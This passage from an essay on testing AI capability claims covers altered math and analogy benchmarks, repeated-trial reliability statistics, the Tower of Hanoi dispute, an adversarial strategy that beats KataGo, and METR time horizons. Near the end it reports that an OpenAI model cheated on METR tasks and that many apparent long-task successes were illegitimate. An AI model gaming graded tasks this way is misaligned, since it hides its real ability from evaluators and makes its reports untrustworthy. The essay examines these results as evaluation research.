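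The problems with two more clauses only weakly support the argument, because they are harder for anyone, and the strongest model, o1-preview, did no worse on them. The argument therefore depends on the results from the problems with new numbers and those with an irrelevant clause.

### Is the drop real?

Each model answered the 100 original problems once. A model with a true success rate of 88% will often score five or six points too high or too low on 100 problems by chance. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) allowed for this and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse with new names and numbers, while one did significantly better. They found weak evidence of a decline across the models as a group.

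Two of those four significant results are doubtful. The published scores for Gemma-7B and Llama3-8B on the new problems, including the spread, are identical to those for the versions tuned to follow instructions. This looks like a copying mistake, which would explain both the largest drop in the study, 24 points for Gemma-7B, and the one significant improvement.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accepted that their results are not statistically significant under the critics' assumptions, but rejected those assumptions. They argued that a true reasoner who can solve a problem will solve every copy that differs only in the names, so the analysis need not allow for chance. Gemma2-9B did not meet this standard, but neither would a person who sometimes miscopies a number. Mirzadeh and colleagues believe that people's results would vary very little on such easy problems,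 which is plausible, but they did not measure this. A model that solves nine copies out of ten is not perfectly reliable, but it may still be able to solve the problem.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran the test again on 20 of the open models, using a statistical method that allows some problems to be harder than others. Eight models showed a significant change in performance when each was considered alone. After a correction for running twenty tests, only Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, still did.

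The drops that were not statistically significant may still be real, because a hundred original problems are too few to establish a five-point drop in a single model. Nineteen of the 20 models scored lower on the new problems, and the average change was a loss of about five points. Eight of the 20 tests were significant at the usual 5% level, where chance alone would produce about one. But all the models answered the same problems, so if the new versions were slightly harder than the originals, nearly every model would lose a few points whether or not it had memorised anything.

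The new versions were probably harder, because they contained larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this in the one template that the original paper prints in full. It draws the total number of toys from between 100 and 500, so it could not have produced the original problem, where the total was 62. Długosz and colleagues found a shift towards larger numbers across the whole set. For each problem, they added up the logarithms of the whole numbers in the text, which roughly measures how many digits the model has to handle. Once they took this into account, the drop was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

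Mirzadeh and colleagues had considered this objection and thought the effect too small to matter. They checked the calculations in one Gemma model's written answers and found that 98.9% were right on the original problems and 98.3% on the new ones. But small differences add up over several steps. A problem with four calculations would come out right 95.7% of the time at the first rate and 93.4% at the second. Arithmetic errors could therefore account for about two points of that model's eight-point drop.

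They seem to account for much more in Phi-2. Its score fell from 60% on the original problems to 40% on the new ones, the largest drop in the rerun. Długosz and colleagues then asked the model to write a short Python program for each problem, and ran the programs. It scored 63% on the originals and 67% on the new problems. Phi-2 could evidently still work out which operations a problem called for but had trouble carrying them out. The drop is relevant to a claim that a model cannot do sums, but it is poor evidence that the model cannot reason.

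Changing the prompt format also made the drop insignificant in most of the other models, with five of the eight showing no significant drop in any of the four alternative formats. Some of this was to be expected, because the team had picked these models for their large drops, and extreme results tend to shrink on a second measurement. For two models, Gemma-2-9B and Mathstral, the size of the numbers did not explain the original drop. Długosz and colleagues think learned patterns are the most likely cause, though they cannot rule out that these models are just very sensitive to format. This leaves a case for memorised patterns in two small models, which is not enough to support a conclusion about language models in general.

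### The smaller kiwis

None of this explains the effect of the irrelevant clause. Ivanova and colleagues confirmed that every model did significantly worse with it, and Długosz and colleagues did not test it. The mistakes also follow a pattern, as BERT's did. School problems nearly always require every number in them, so using all of them is a good shortcut, and a model that used it would answer 185.

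But the models did not follow the shortcut consistently. A model that always did would get almost none of these problems right, and GPT-4o got 63%. Even taken at face value, the result means an irrelevant clause misled GPT-4o on about a third of the problems it could otherwise solve. That is a serious weakness for anyone who relies on it, but a model that could not tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones at all should have done much worse.

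It is also unclear how many of the added clauses were irrelevant. In one problem, someone buys ten loaves at $9 and ten muffins at $3, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, because giving food away does not change what it cost. o1-preview and o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. A person might well do the same, since there is no other reason for the question to mention the donation. But o1-preview made a clear mistake on another problem, which gives the current prices of some school supplies, mentions that prices were 10% lower last year, and asks what the buyer should pay now. The model took 10% off and answered $261.90 instead of $291.

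In a March 2026 rerun, researchers tried to separate these two kinds of problem. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released its problems with irrelevant clauses, so the researchers used a language model to write 945 new ones. They then used another company's model to check whether each clause was irrelevant, and only 117 passed. One rejected clause reclassified some of a basketball player's three-point baskets as two-pointers, which could change his total.

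On the full set, the drops were about as large as in the original study. On the approved problems, the scores of GPT-4o and two newer Claude models dropped by between zero and two points, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers used the GPT-4o release that was current in 2024, so its improvement came from the choice of problems, not from progress in AI.

One weakness of the rerun is that the language model used as a filter might reject a clause because it would mislead a language model, which would remove the very failures the test was meant to find. A second model given the same job approved 36% of the problems instead of 12%, and the two often disagreed, but the drop disappeared with either selection. With only 117 problems, the rerun could miss a loss of three or four points, but not one of thirty. It is therefore very doubtful that the original 32-point drop measured a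 failure to reason.

The obvious way to find out which clauses are ambiguous is to give the problems to people. Children make mistakes of this kind. Around 1980, researchers in Grenoble told primary school pupils that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked for the captain's age. Most of the pupils calculated one. They had probably learned what school problems are usually like, and few people would conclude that they could not reason.

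These objections do not explain every failure. The models of 2024 sometimes used a number that the wording clearly ruled out, as o1-preview did with last year's prices. Small open models were less accurate with larger numbers or longer problems, and some depended heavily on the format of the prompt. These failures are good reasons not to trust such a model with a company's accounts, but they do not establish that language models only imitate reasoning. The strongest models' scores on problems with new numbers are evidence against that claim.

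### Shuffled alphabets

Psychologists have had a similar argument about analogies, and they also tested people. In a letter-string problem, *abcd* changes to *abce*, and the solver has to change *ijkl* in the same way. Most people answer *ijkm*. In 2023 Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported that GPT-3 did better on average than 57 undergraduates on most types of these problems. They concluded that it had developed the ability to reason by analogy without training on the task.

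The alphabet appears in its usual order all over the web, so a model could be relying on familiar sequences. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, tried problems with an altered alphabet and found that GPT-3 did worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new places, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new alphabet above each problem. If *b* and *u* trade places, for example, the letter after *a* is *u*. They gave the problems to about 260 people and to GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

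On the simplest problems, people did about equally well with every alphabet, while the models did worse as the alphabet became stranger. Across all alphabets, people solved 75% of these problems, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. *Can large language models generalize analogy solving like children can?* (2024) reports that the models scored about 60% with the ordinary alphabet. The gap was much smaller on harder problems, in which the second string might run backwards or have letters doubled. With one such complication, people solved 36% and GPT-3 33%.

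In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024), Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied that the altered task requires counting as well as analogy. To find the letter two places after *k* in a shuffled alphabet, the solver has to locate *k* in a list and count along. Language models at the time were bad at counting. Webb and colleagues gave the shuffled problems to a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code, without telling it to use the code for counting. This version did about as well as people, while GPT-4 without code did significantly worse.

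Lewis and Mitchell had anticipated part of this objection. They had asked the models to name the letter before or after a given one in each new alphabet, and the models usually could. But a model that can find one neighbour may still make mistakes when it has to find several and also work out the rule. The check therefore weakens the counting explanation but does not rule it out.

A bigger problem with the code experiment is that it changed two things at once. Webb and colleagues told the version without code to give only the answer, while the version with code could write out its reasoning and usually did. Its improvement may have come partly from writing out its reasoning, not only from running code. Either explanation counts against the view that GPT-4 could not reason by analogy, because in both cases the first setup had kept it from succeeding. But the explanations differ on whether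 counting was the obstacle, and testing a version that could reason at length without running code would have distinguished them.

The two sides can also both be right, because they tested different systems. GPT-4 did poorly on these problems when it answered immediately and about as well as people when it had a code tool. The second result refutes the claim that no system built on GPT-4 could solve them, but it does not support the 2023 claim that GPT-3 had a general ability to reason by analogy without help.

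Lewis and Mitchell have stronger evidence from a different puzzle, a three-by-three grid of numbers with one missing. In the original version, designed by Webb and colleagues, the missing number is always at the bottom right. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the gap to other places, GPT-4's score fell from 81% to 48%. People's score rose from 72% to 77%, so the change didn't make the puzzles harder for them. GPT-4 could identify the gap's location in all nine positions. Replacing the digits with symbols made almost no difference to either GPT-4's or people's scores.

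Moving the gap requires no extra counting, so the reply about shuffled alphabets does not apply. A likely explanation is that when the gap comes last, the answer is the next thing in the text, which is what a language model learns to predict. The score of 81% therefore overstated how well GPT-4 could handle grids in general. But 48% is far more than guessing would produce when the solver has to supply the answer, so GPT-4 had some of the ability. It also had to answer as briefly as possible. Lewis and Mitchell chose this restriction to test the 2023 claim on its own terms, and they left models trained to reason for later work.

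Lewis and Mitchell found another weakness when a model had to choose which of two stories was the better analogy to a third. In the 2023 data, GPT-4 was right 16 times out of 18 when the correct story came first, but only 11 times out of 18 when it came second. The order of the answers is irrelevant to the analogy, and it did not affect people in Lewis and Mitchell's own tests. The published version of their article, *Evaluating the robustness of analogical reasoning in GPT models* (2025), has a title that fits the evidence better than the original did, since they tested only GPT models.

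### Newer models

Counting is much less of an obstacle for language models than it was. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) includes a letter-counting test on which six models together got 80.3% right without reasoning and 99.3% with it. Two Claude models were right every time in both conditions. The test had only five different items, and counting letters in a word is a different task from finding a place in a shuffled alphabet. Still, anyone who attributes a model's failure on such an alphabet to an inability to count should first check whether that model can count.

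*In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) reports that two small open models largely solved ordinary letter-string problems, like *abc* to *abd*, after seeing two examples. They had more trouble when the rule was to move the first letter back by one. A small Gemma model copied the unchanged last letter correctly every time but got the changed letter right only 24% of the time. This suggests it recognised most of the pattern but failed at stepping backwards through the alphabet, which people also find harder than stepping forwards.

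Models trained to reason handle some altered tests well, but they can still struggle with arithmetic. *Can Large Reasoning Models do Analogical Reasoning under Perceptual Uncertainty?* (2025) describes grid puzzles with numbers up to 10, 100 or 1,000. When the maximum rose from 10 to 1,000, the overall score of OpenAI's o1 fell only from 88% to 86%, but its accuracy on arithmetic fell from 80% to 68%. There were only 100 puzzles, so the overall change could easily be due to chance. The fall in arithmetic resembles what happened to Phi-2, a far weaker model.

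### What makes an alteration fair

A drop between an original test and an altered one can have several sources:

drop = lost shortcut + added difficulty + added demands on other abilities + chance

A drop in score on an altered test counts against the ability only to the extent that it comes from losing a shortcut. Anyone citing the drop as evidence therefore has to show that its other causes are small. The altered test counts only if the alteration leaves the required ability and the difficulty unchanged, and if people get the same items. Pfungst's control meets the first condition almost perfectly. GSM-Symbolic's larger numbers do not meet it, and neither does a shuffled alphabet if the solver cannot count.

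Testing people on the same items can reveal faults in them. If people also do worse on the altered version, it is probably harder, and if they disagree about the answer, the question is probably ambiguous. Hodel and West tested people to check that their problems were valid, and did not treat the comparison as evidence about GPT-3. Test writers can be badly wrong about how people will answer. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people questions from nine benchmarks, mostly about social and moral judgement. The participants agreed with the official answers only 69.7% of the time. On one benchmark, which asks whether a remark is supportive, they agreed 45% of the time, less than guessing would produce. A model that scored 70% on such a test might be answering just as people do.

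A fair comparison also has to test people and models under the same conditions. *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) describes a study in which people beat language models at tracking grammar through deeply nested clauses. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, but the models had received none of these. When another researcher, Andrew Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better. Lewis and Mitchell's experiment had a milder version of this problem. Their participants worked through an example and saw its solution before starting, but the models did not.

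Even when people and models take a test under the same conditions, comparing their scores cannot reveal a difficulty that affects only machines. Millière and Rathkopf point out that people also have to keep their place in a shuffled alphabet, but they can glance back at it, so the extra demand may add little difficulty for them. A steady human score therefore does not prove that an alteration was fair to a model. A tester can check by measuring the suspected extra demand separately, as Lewis and Mitchell did by testing whether models could identify neighbouring letters, or by removing it, as Długosz and colleagues did when they let a computer do Phi-2's sums. The help must not supply the disputed ability. In a test of analogy, a model may use a program that counts letters, but not one that a person wrote to solve letter-string problems.

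Likewise, a success on an altered test rules out a shortcut only if the shortcut would have failed on that test. GSM-Symbolic changes the numbers in its problems, so GPT-4o's score of 95% rules out reliance on memorised answers but not on practice with the same forms of problem. A model that solves grid puzzles with the gap always at the bottom right has not yet shown that it can solve them with the gap elsewhere.

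## Repeated trials: how often a system must succeed

Language models choose their words partly by chance, so a model can solve a problem on one attempt and fail it on the next. Testers cannot detect this if they try each question only once. If they repeat each question, they can report three success rates, which can differ widely for the same model.

### Three ways to count successes

Suppose a model succeeds at a task on 80% of attempts, each independent of the others, and makes eight attempts.

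| Measure | Usual name | Value | Claim that a high value counts against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on an average attempt | pass@1 | 80% | "It usually fails at X" |
| At least one success in eight | pass@8 | 1 − 0.2⁸, over 99.9% | "It never manages X" |
| Success on all eight | pass^8 | 0.8⁸, about 17% | "Nobody can depend on it to do X" |

*DMAIC-Bench* (2026) traces the at-least-once rate to a 2021 paper on code-writing models and the all-attempts rate to τ-bench, a 2024 test of AI agents. The at-least-once rate suits code because a programmer can run automatic tests on eight programs and keep one that passes, and it suits proofs for the same reason. Where nobody can check the output, a high at-least-once rate means only that a builder who cherry-picks results will have a success to show. A customer-service agent that refunds the wrong order once in eight attempts does damage that the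 other seven don't undo, so anyone who wants to run it unsupervised needs the all-attempts rate.

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) had eighteen models attempt each of 507 simulated office tasks twenty times. The tasks included changing a hotel booking and updating an insurance claim. A program played the customer, and other programs checked that the model had changed the right records and no others. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B succeeded on 51.7% of attempts. It completed 89.4% of the tasks at least once, but only 10.9% all twenty times. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.5% of attempts and completed 47.5% of the tasks all twenty times.

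If every task had been equally hard for Opus 5, with a 66.5% chance of success each time, it would have done only 0.03% of them twenty times in a row. The tasks must therefore have differed greatly in difficulty. Opus 5 did nearly half of them every time and averaged about 36% on the rest, so it is possible that hardly any task had a success rate near 66.5%. Qwen's average was about fifteen points lower, but it succeeded only some of the time on more than three quarters of its tasks. If a business could tell in advance which tasks Opus 5 would do reliably, it could give Opus 5 far more work than the two averages suggest.

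One run per task does not show which tasks an agent passes reliably. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reran benchmark tasks five times and found that an agent passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. The average score hardly changed between runs because lucky passes and unlucky failures cancelled out. A single run can therefore give the right overall score but the wrong result for many individual tasks.

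### Three hundred in a row

A system's long run of successes gives an upper bound on its failure rate. If the failure rate is *f*, the chance of *n* successes in a row is (1 − *f*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives *f* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after *n* independent trials without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

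So a claim of 99% reliability requires about 300 straight successes, and a claim of 99.9% requires about 3,000. A single failure raises the first figure to about 470. Twenty straight successes, the most that any model could achieve on one of Li and colleagues' tasks, are still compatible with a failure rate of 14%.

The trials must also resemble the cases the claim covers. Three hundred successes at changing the same booking support a claim about that booking but are poor evidence about bookings in general, and more repetitions would not change that.

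The all-attempts rate is especially hard to estimate from small samples, and ten trials are too few to estimate it for eight attempts. *AgentWorld* (2026) estimates a 2.2% chance of eight successes in a row for an agent that succeeds in 8 of 10 trials, far below the 17% in the table above. It uses a standard formula, which gives 2.2% because only one of the 45 ways to pick eight of the ten trials includes all eight successes. If many testers each ran ten trials on an agent with a true success rate of 80%, their estimates from this formula would average 17%, but a tester who saw nine successes would get 20%, and one who saw ten would get 100%.

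The rule works in reverse for failures. No successes in 25 independent trials leaves room for a success rate of up to about 11%. This limit applies to sceptics who report that a model scored zero as much as it does to enthusiasts.

### Puzzles that grow

In June 2025 a group at Apple, including several of the people behind GSM-Symbolic, published the best-known failure experiment on models trained to reason. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules:

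- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg, one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks the shortest solution has 2^*n* − 1 moves.
- Checker Jumping: swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers on a line with one empty space, by sliding and jumping forwards. This takes (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take actors and their agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be near another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.
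- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks into a given pattern.

The models had to write out every move, and a program checked whether each move was legal and whether the last one reached the goal. Each model made 25 attempts at each puzzle size. On small puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models and wrote less text. On medium puzzles, the reasoning models did better. On larger ones, the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero or close to it, which Shojaee and colleagues called a collapse. In the Tower of Hanoi, the collapse began at seven or eight disks.

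Two further results made the failure seem deeper. As the puzzles grew, the models at first wrote longer reasoning before answering, but near the point of collapse their reasoning became shorter, even though most answers were well under the length limit. When the prompt contained the full method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, so that the models only had to follow it, they still collapsed at about the same puzzle size. The same happened with Checker Jumping. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that these models lack generalizable reasoning beyond a certain level of complexity.

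The second result can be read the other way. If the models had failed because they could not work out a method, supplying one should have helped. It didn't, so they probably failed because they could not carry out a long procedure in writing without a slip. That is a weakness, but many people who can explain how to solve the Tower of Hanoi might share it. The Apple team reported no human scores on the puzzles.

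### The joke that was partly right

Within days, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by Claude Opus. Lawsen objected that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Six or more pairs cannot cross under the rules in a boat that holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had scored every answer to these puzzles as a failure, even when a model correctly said the puzzle was impossible.

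Lawsen also blamed limits on the length of answers. A move takes about ten tokens to write, so a 64,000-token limit leaves room for the 4,095 moves of twelve disks but not the 8,191 of thirteen. The limit therefore explains failures with thirteen or more disks, but not with eight, which need only 255 moves. Lawsen admitted in his corrected version that the collapse came well before the limit. He suggested instead that the models chose to stop early, and cited one that broke off with a remark about not making the answer too long.

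In a revised paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than twelve disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied mainly that the models had already failed on short, solvable puzzles. The models failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes eleven crossings. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, their first mistake typically came around the fortieth move. Abbreviating a long answer would leave out later moves, but it would not explain an early mistake.

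By mid-June 2025, before the revised paper came out, Lawsen had said that he never meant the reply seriously. According to The Decoder, he called it a joke filled with errors, and Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes him describing it as "obvious satire". Kellogg adds, correctly, that it still identified real problems. Lawsen's intentions have no bearing on whether six pairs can cross in a boat for three, which is a mathematical question. They matter more for claims that rest on his word, such as his report that four models had very high accuracy when he asked them for a program that solves the fifteen-disk puzzle. He ran too few of those trials to give a reliable success rate.

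Lawrence Chan, a researcher at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, made the same point about programs in *beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. As The Decoder summarises his argument, a model that can write a short program for the puzzle has a working understanding of it, and shorter reasoning on huge puzzles may be a sensible response to a hopeless method. Shojaee and colleagues answered that such programs are probably in the training data, so writing one is no evidence of reasoning. This memorization objection has force for such a famous puzzle, but it leaves them with a narrower finding than their title suggests. The models could produce the general method, by recall or otherwise, but could not apply it by hand for hundreds of moves.

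In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (July 2025), Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues reran two of the puzzles on a different model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with ten trials per setting. They asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, with each request continuing from where the last one ended. Gemini still failed at around eight disks, which is further evidence against answer length as the cause. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth endlessly without breaking a rule.

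The River Crossing results were quite different when the group used only solvable puzzles. The models Apple had tested failed at three pairs, but Gemini had little trouble with two or three pairs in a boat for two, so the failure does not apply to reasoning models in general. Gemini also took 100 pairs across in a boat for four.

That last success is less impressive than it sounds, because a boat for four lets two pairs cross and one pair return, and repeating this gets everyone across in 197 crossings. Every actor is always beside their own agent, so these moves never break a rule. The hardest settings were four and especially five pairs in a boat for three, where no such routine works. The 100-pair result does show that Gemini could write nearly 200 correct moves in a row when each was easy, and that the number of moves is a bad measure of difficulty.

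### How small errors compound

A model that rarely makes a mistake can still fail nearly every long task. If each move is correct with probability *p*, independently of the others, a solution with *T* moves is free of errors with probability *p*^*T*.

| Disks | Moves | At 99% per move | At 99.9% per move | At 99.99% per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% | 99.7% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% | 97% |
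| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% | 90% |
| 12 | 4,095 | almost 0 | 2% | 66% |

Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so it roughly squares the chance of success. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, its chance of success drops from 73% with five disks to 8% with eight. This looks like a sudden collapse on a graph, even though the model's accuracy per move is unchanged. A sharp fall in the final score therefore does not prove that the puzzle has crossed some threshold of complexity.

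Still, a constant error rate does not fit Apple's results. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks. If that means it solved 95% of attempts, it got about 99.8% of moves right. At that rate, only 15% of ten-disk attempts would contain a mistake in the first hundred moves, but the first mistake typically came within that span. The model must have made more errors per move on the larger puzzle, even near the start.

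Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out chance in another way, by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, which removes randomness from its sampling. On the Tower of Hanoi, it still collapsed at eight disks, a size it solved 18% of the time with normal sampling. This shows that randomness was not the main cause, but a model without randomness can still make mistakes, so the test does not rule out compounding errors. In Blocks World, the same change made the model collapse at four blocks instead of thirty.

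The formula's weak point is its assumption that errors are independent, which can fail in several ways. Lawsen objected that the formula ignores a model's capacity to adapt, and a model that detects and corrects its mistakes will do better than *p*^*T*. If a model makes one error per thousand moves but corrects nine in ten of them, its chance of solving the ten-disk puzzle rises from 36% to 90%. Errors may also cluster in a few attempts, which leaves more of the others free of errors, as happened with Opus 5's office tasks, where the failures were concentrated on the hard ones.

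Before each move, a model reads everything it has written so far, so one wrong move, or just a very long answer, can also make the next move more likely to be wrong. *LEAD* (2026) describes a remedy on the same puzzles, which is to give the model only the current position each time, without the history. So *p*^*T* is a useful first estimate, but a bad basis for saying that language models must always fail at long tasks.

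### A million moves

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues took the same remedy much further in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). Their system solved the Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. It used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model with no training in long reasoning.

The result depended heavily on the test setup. For every move, the software made fresh calls to the model. The prompt contained the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to give the next move and the resulting position. The software discarded any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, since these were signs that the model's reasoning had gone wrong. It counted each remaining answer as a vote and kept calling the model until one answer led every other by three votes.

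If a vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to a single rival, the right answer wins with probability

1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)³)

At *p* = 0.999, voting would select the wrong answer about once in a billion moves, and the whole solution would be error-free 99.9% of the time. Without voting, the solution would contain about a thousand mistakes on average.

This calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and Meyerson and colleagues checked whether they were. If so, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two moves in the whole run. Both were wrong noticeably more often than that, especially when a lenient program repaired badly formatted answers instead of discarding them, and one move needed eighteen rounds of voting. Some positions were evidently harder than others for the model, but the voting had enough margin to handle them.

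A million moves without a mistake implies, by the rule of three, an error rate below about three per million moves, at least for moves like these. This refutes the claim that systems built on language models inevitably go wrong after a few hundred steps. It also weakens the most damaging finding in *The Illusion of Thinking*, that models failed to follow a method supplied in the prompt, because a small model followed one for a million moves when it handled them one at a time. Its error rate hardly changed as the number of disks grew, which suggests that the models Apple tested had trouble with keeping track of a long answer, not with the individual moves.

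The result does not affect other claims, because the model did not have to find the strategy and the software stored the position. Whether such software counts as part of the system depends on which system the original claim was about. Apple's claim was about models reasoning unaided in a single answer, and it still stands for the models of early 2025.

### Superhuman and beatable

So far the difficulty of a task has been fixed or random. A success rate can be much lower when someone searches for the cases a system handles worst.

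The program KataGo is, on average, far better than any human at the board game Go. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes another program, trained to find KataGo's weaknesses, that beats it with an unusual strategy. KataGo ends up with a ring-shaped group of stones and does not detect that the group is about to be captured. The strategy still works when KataGo examines up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, learned the strategy and used it without a computer's help to win convincingly against several superhuman programs.

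KataGo's developer then added examples of the attack to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack still won 65% of games against one retrained KataGo and 56% against a later one. The original attack had won more often, so the retraining helped, but it did not remove KataGo's weakness in these positions, which human players find easy.

Average reliability is the success rate over the cases that normally come up, and worst-case reliability is the success rate on the worst case anyone can find. KataGo's average against ordinary opponents is close to 100%, and its worst case is below 50%. More ordinary games would not have exposed the difference, because ordinary opponents almost never play this way. Three hundred straight wins against professionals would be good evidence that KataGo wins at least 99% of its games against such opponents,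 but no evidence of how it would do against an opponent who has studied its weaknesses.

The attack refutes the claim that no human can now beat the best machines, but it doesn't undo the refutation of "machines cannot beat the best human players". It also casts doubt on the idea that KataGo understands Go as people do, since any competent player can see that a surrounded ring of stones is in danger. The comparison with humans isn't quite even, though, because the attacking program trained on many games against a version of KataGo that didn't learn from them. Nobody has been able to train a program against a human champion in this way.

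Worst-case reliability matters most where someone gains from a failure, as a thief does from fooling a bank's fraud detector. For a system that drafts recipes, average reliability is usually enough. Marcus was looking for worst cases when he searched for drawings that GPT-4o could not make, so half a dozen clear failures in an hour were compatible with success on most prompts.

### Who sets the threshold

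When the question is whether to use a system, the person who will use it has the best claim to set the success rate it must reach. Suppose a success saves *B* dollars and a failure costs *C* dollars. Using the system pays on average only if its success rate is above *C*/(*B* + *C*). If a success saves $10, the threshold is 50% when a failure costs $10 and 99% when a failure costs $990. Someone who can check each answer quickly can accept a much lower rate, because a failure then wastes only the time spent checking and trying again.

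Epoch AI, a research organisation, applied a standard of this kind in November 2026. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work and asked whether the results would be acceptable from an employee. No model met the standard, including the two that led Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Epoch therefore has good reason not to hand over those tasks, but the result is a poor reason to say that machines cannot do research work, because an employer's standard covers much more than the ability in question.

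For a general claim about ability, human performance is usually a fairer threshold. People who say a colleague can translate don't mean she never makes a mistake, and a critic who demands perfection from a machine should say why. But human baselines often leave out failed attempts. METR, for example, measures a task's difficulty by how long skilled people take to do it, and averages only the successful attempts. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, estimates that allowing for the failed attempts would raise the models' results by 28% to 47%.

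The number of successes needed also depends on how the original claim is worded. A single success refutes "No machine can write out the solution for ten disks." Refuting "Machines can't be trusted with long procedures" takes a high success rate, and only the person who made the claim can say how high. If they decline to do so before the trials, no result can count against them. An enthusiast who replies with an at-least-once rate doesn't refute the claim either, because that rate shows only that success is possible, and the claim is about dependability.

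### Reporting more than one threshold

When people disagree about how often a system must succeed, testers can report results for several success rates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does this for software tasks. Agents attempt each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates their chance of success to the time the task takes a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success, and its 80% horizon is defined the same way. Both horizons are measured in the human expert's time, and the model usually takes much less.

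Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures, with 95% confidence intervals, for models released in early 2026:

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 hours (3.1–12.8) | 54 minutes (24–109) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6.4 hours (3.9–11.6) | 90 minutes (52–159) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | 17.4 hours (8.5–55.1) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |

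The success rate we require can determine whether a system refutes the claim that machines cannot do a programming task that takes an expert a full working day. On tasks like METR's, Claude Opus 4.6 refutes it if 50% is enough, but falls far short if the threshold is 80%. The threshold may also affect which model looks better. Opus 4.6 has almost twice Gemini's time horizon at 50% and a shorter one at 80%, although the confidence intervals overlap so much that the order could be due to chance.

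A model with a 50% horizon of two hours can succeed every time on some two-hour tasks and fail every time on others. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. Estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks would ruin the estimate. If one task in a hundred is impossible, even a perfect agent scores only 99%. Extending the curve through Opus 4.6's two published figures gives a 99% horizon of about 19 seconds, but this is no substitute for testing on more short tasks. The number mainly reflects the shape of the curve, which the model's results on long tasks helped to determine.

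The curve's shape is open to criticism even within the range of the data. Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* and found that tasks lasting between 2 and 30 minutes were all about equally hard for the models. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

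Long tasks have become the main difficulty. Only 5 of the 228 tasks take people sixteen hours or more, so METR warns that it cannot reliably measure horizons above that length. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds much longer tasks and some that require judgement, such as designing a new test for AI models. METR's staff did not consider any of the models' designs useful. On such a task, people can disagree about what counts as a single success as well as how often a model must succeed.

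People can dispute what counts as success even when a program can mark the task. Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks longer than eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. With OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, cheating was so common that METR declined to treat any figure as a robust measurement. The model's 50% horizon was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure, 71 hours if METR left those runs out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counted as success.

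## Evidence about how the answer was produced

When GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tasks, its output passed the marking program, but METR objected to how the model had produced it. Similarly, in many disputes over impossibility claims, the sceptic accepts that the machine's answers are right but objects to how it got them.

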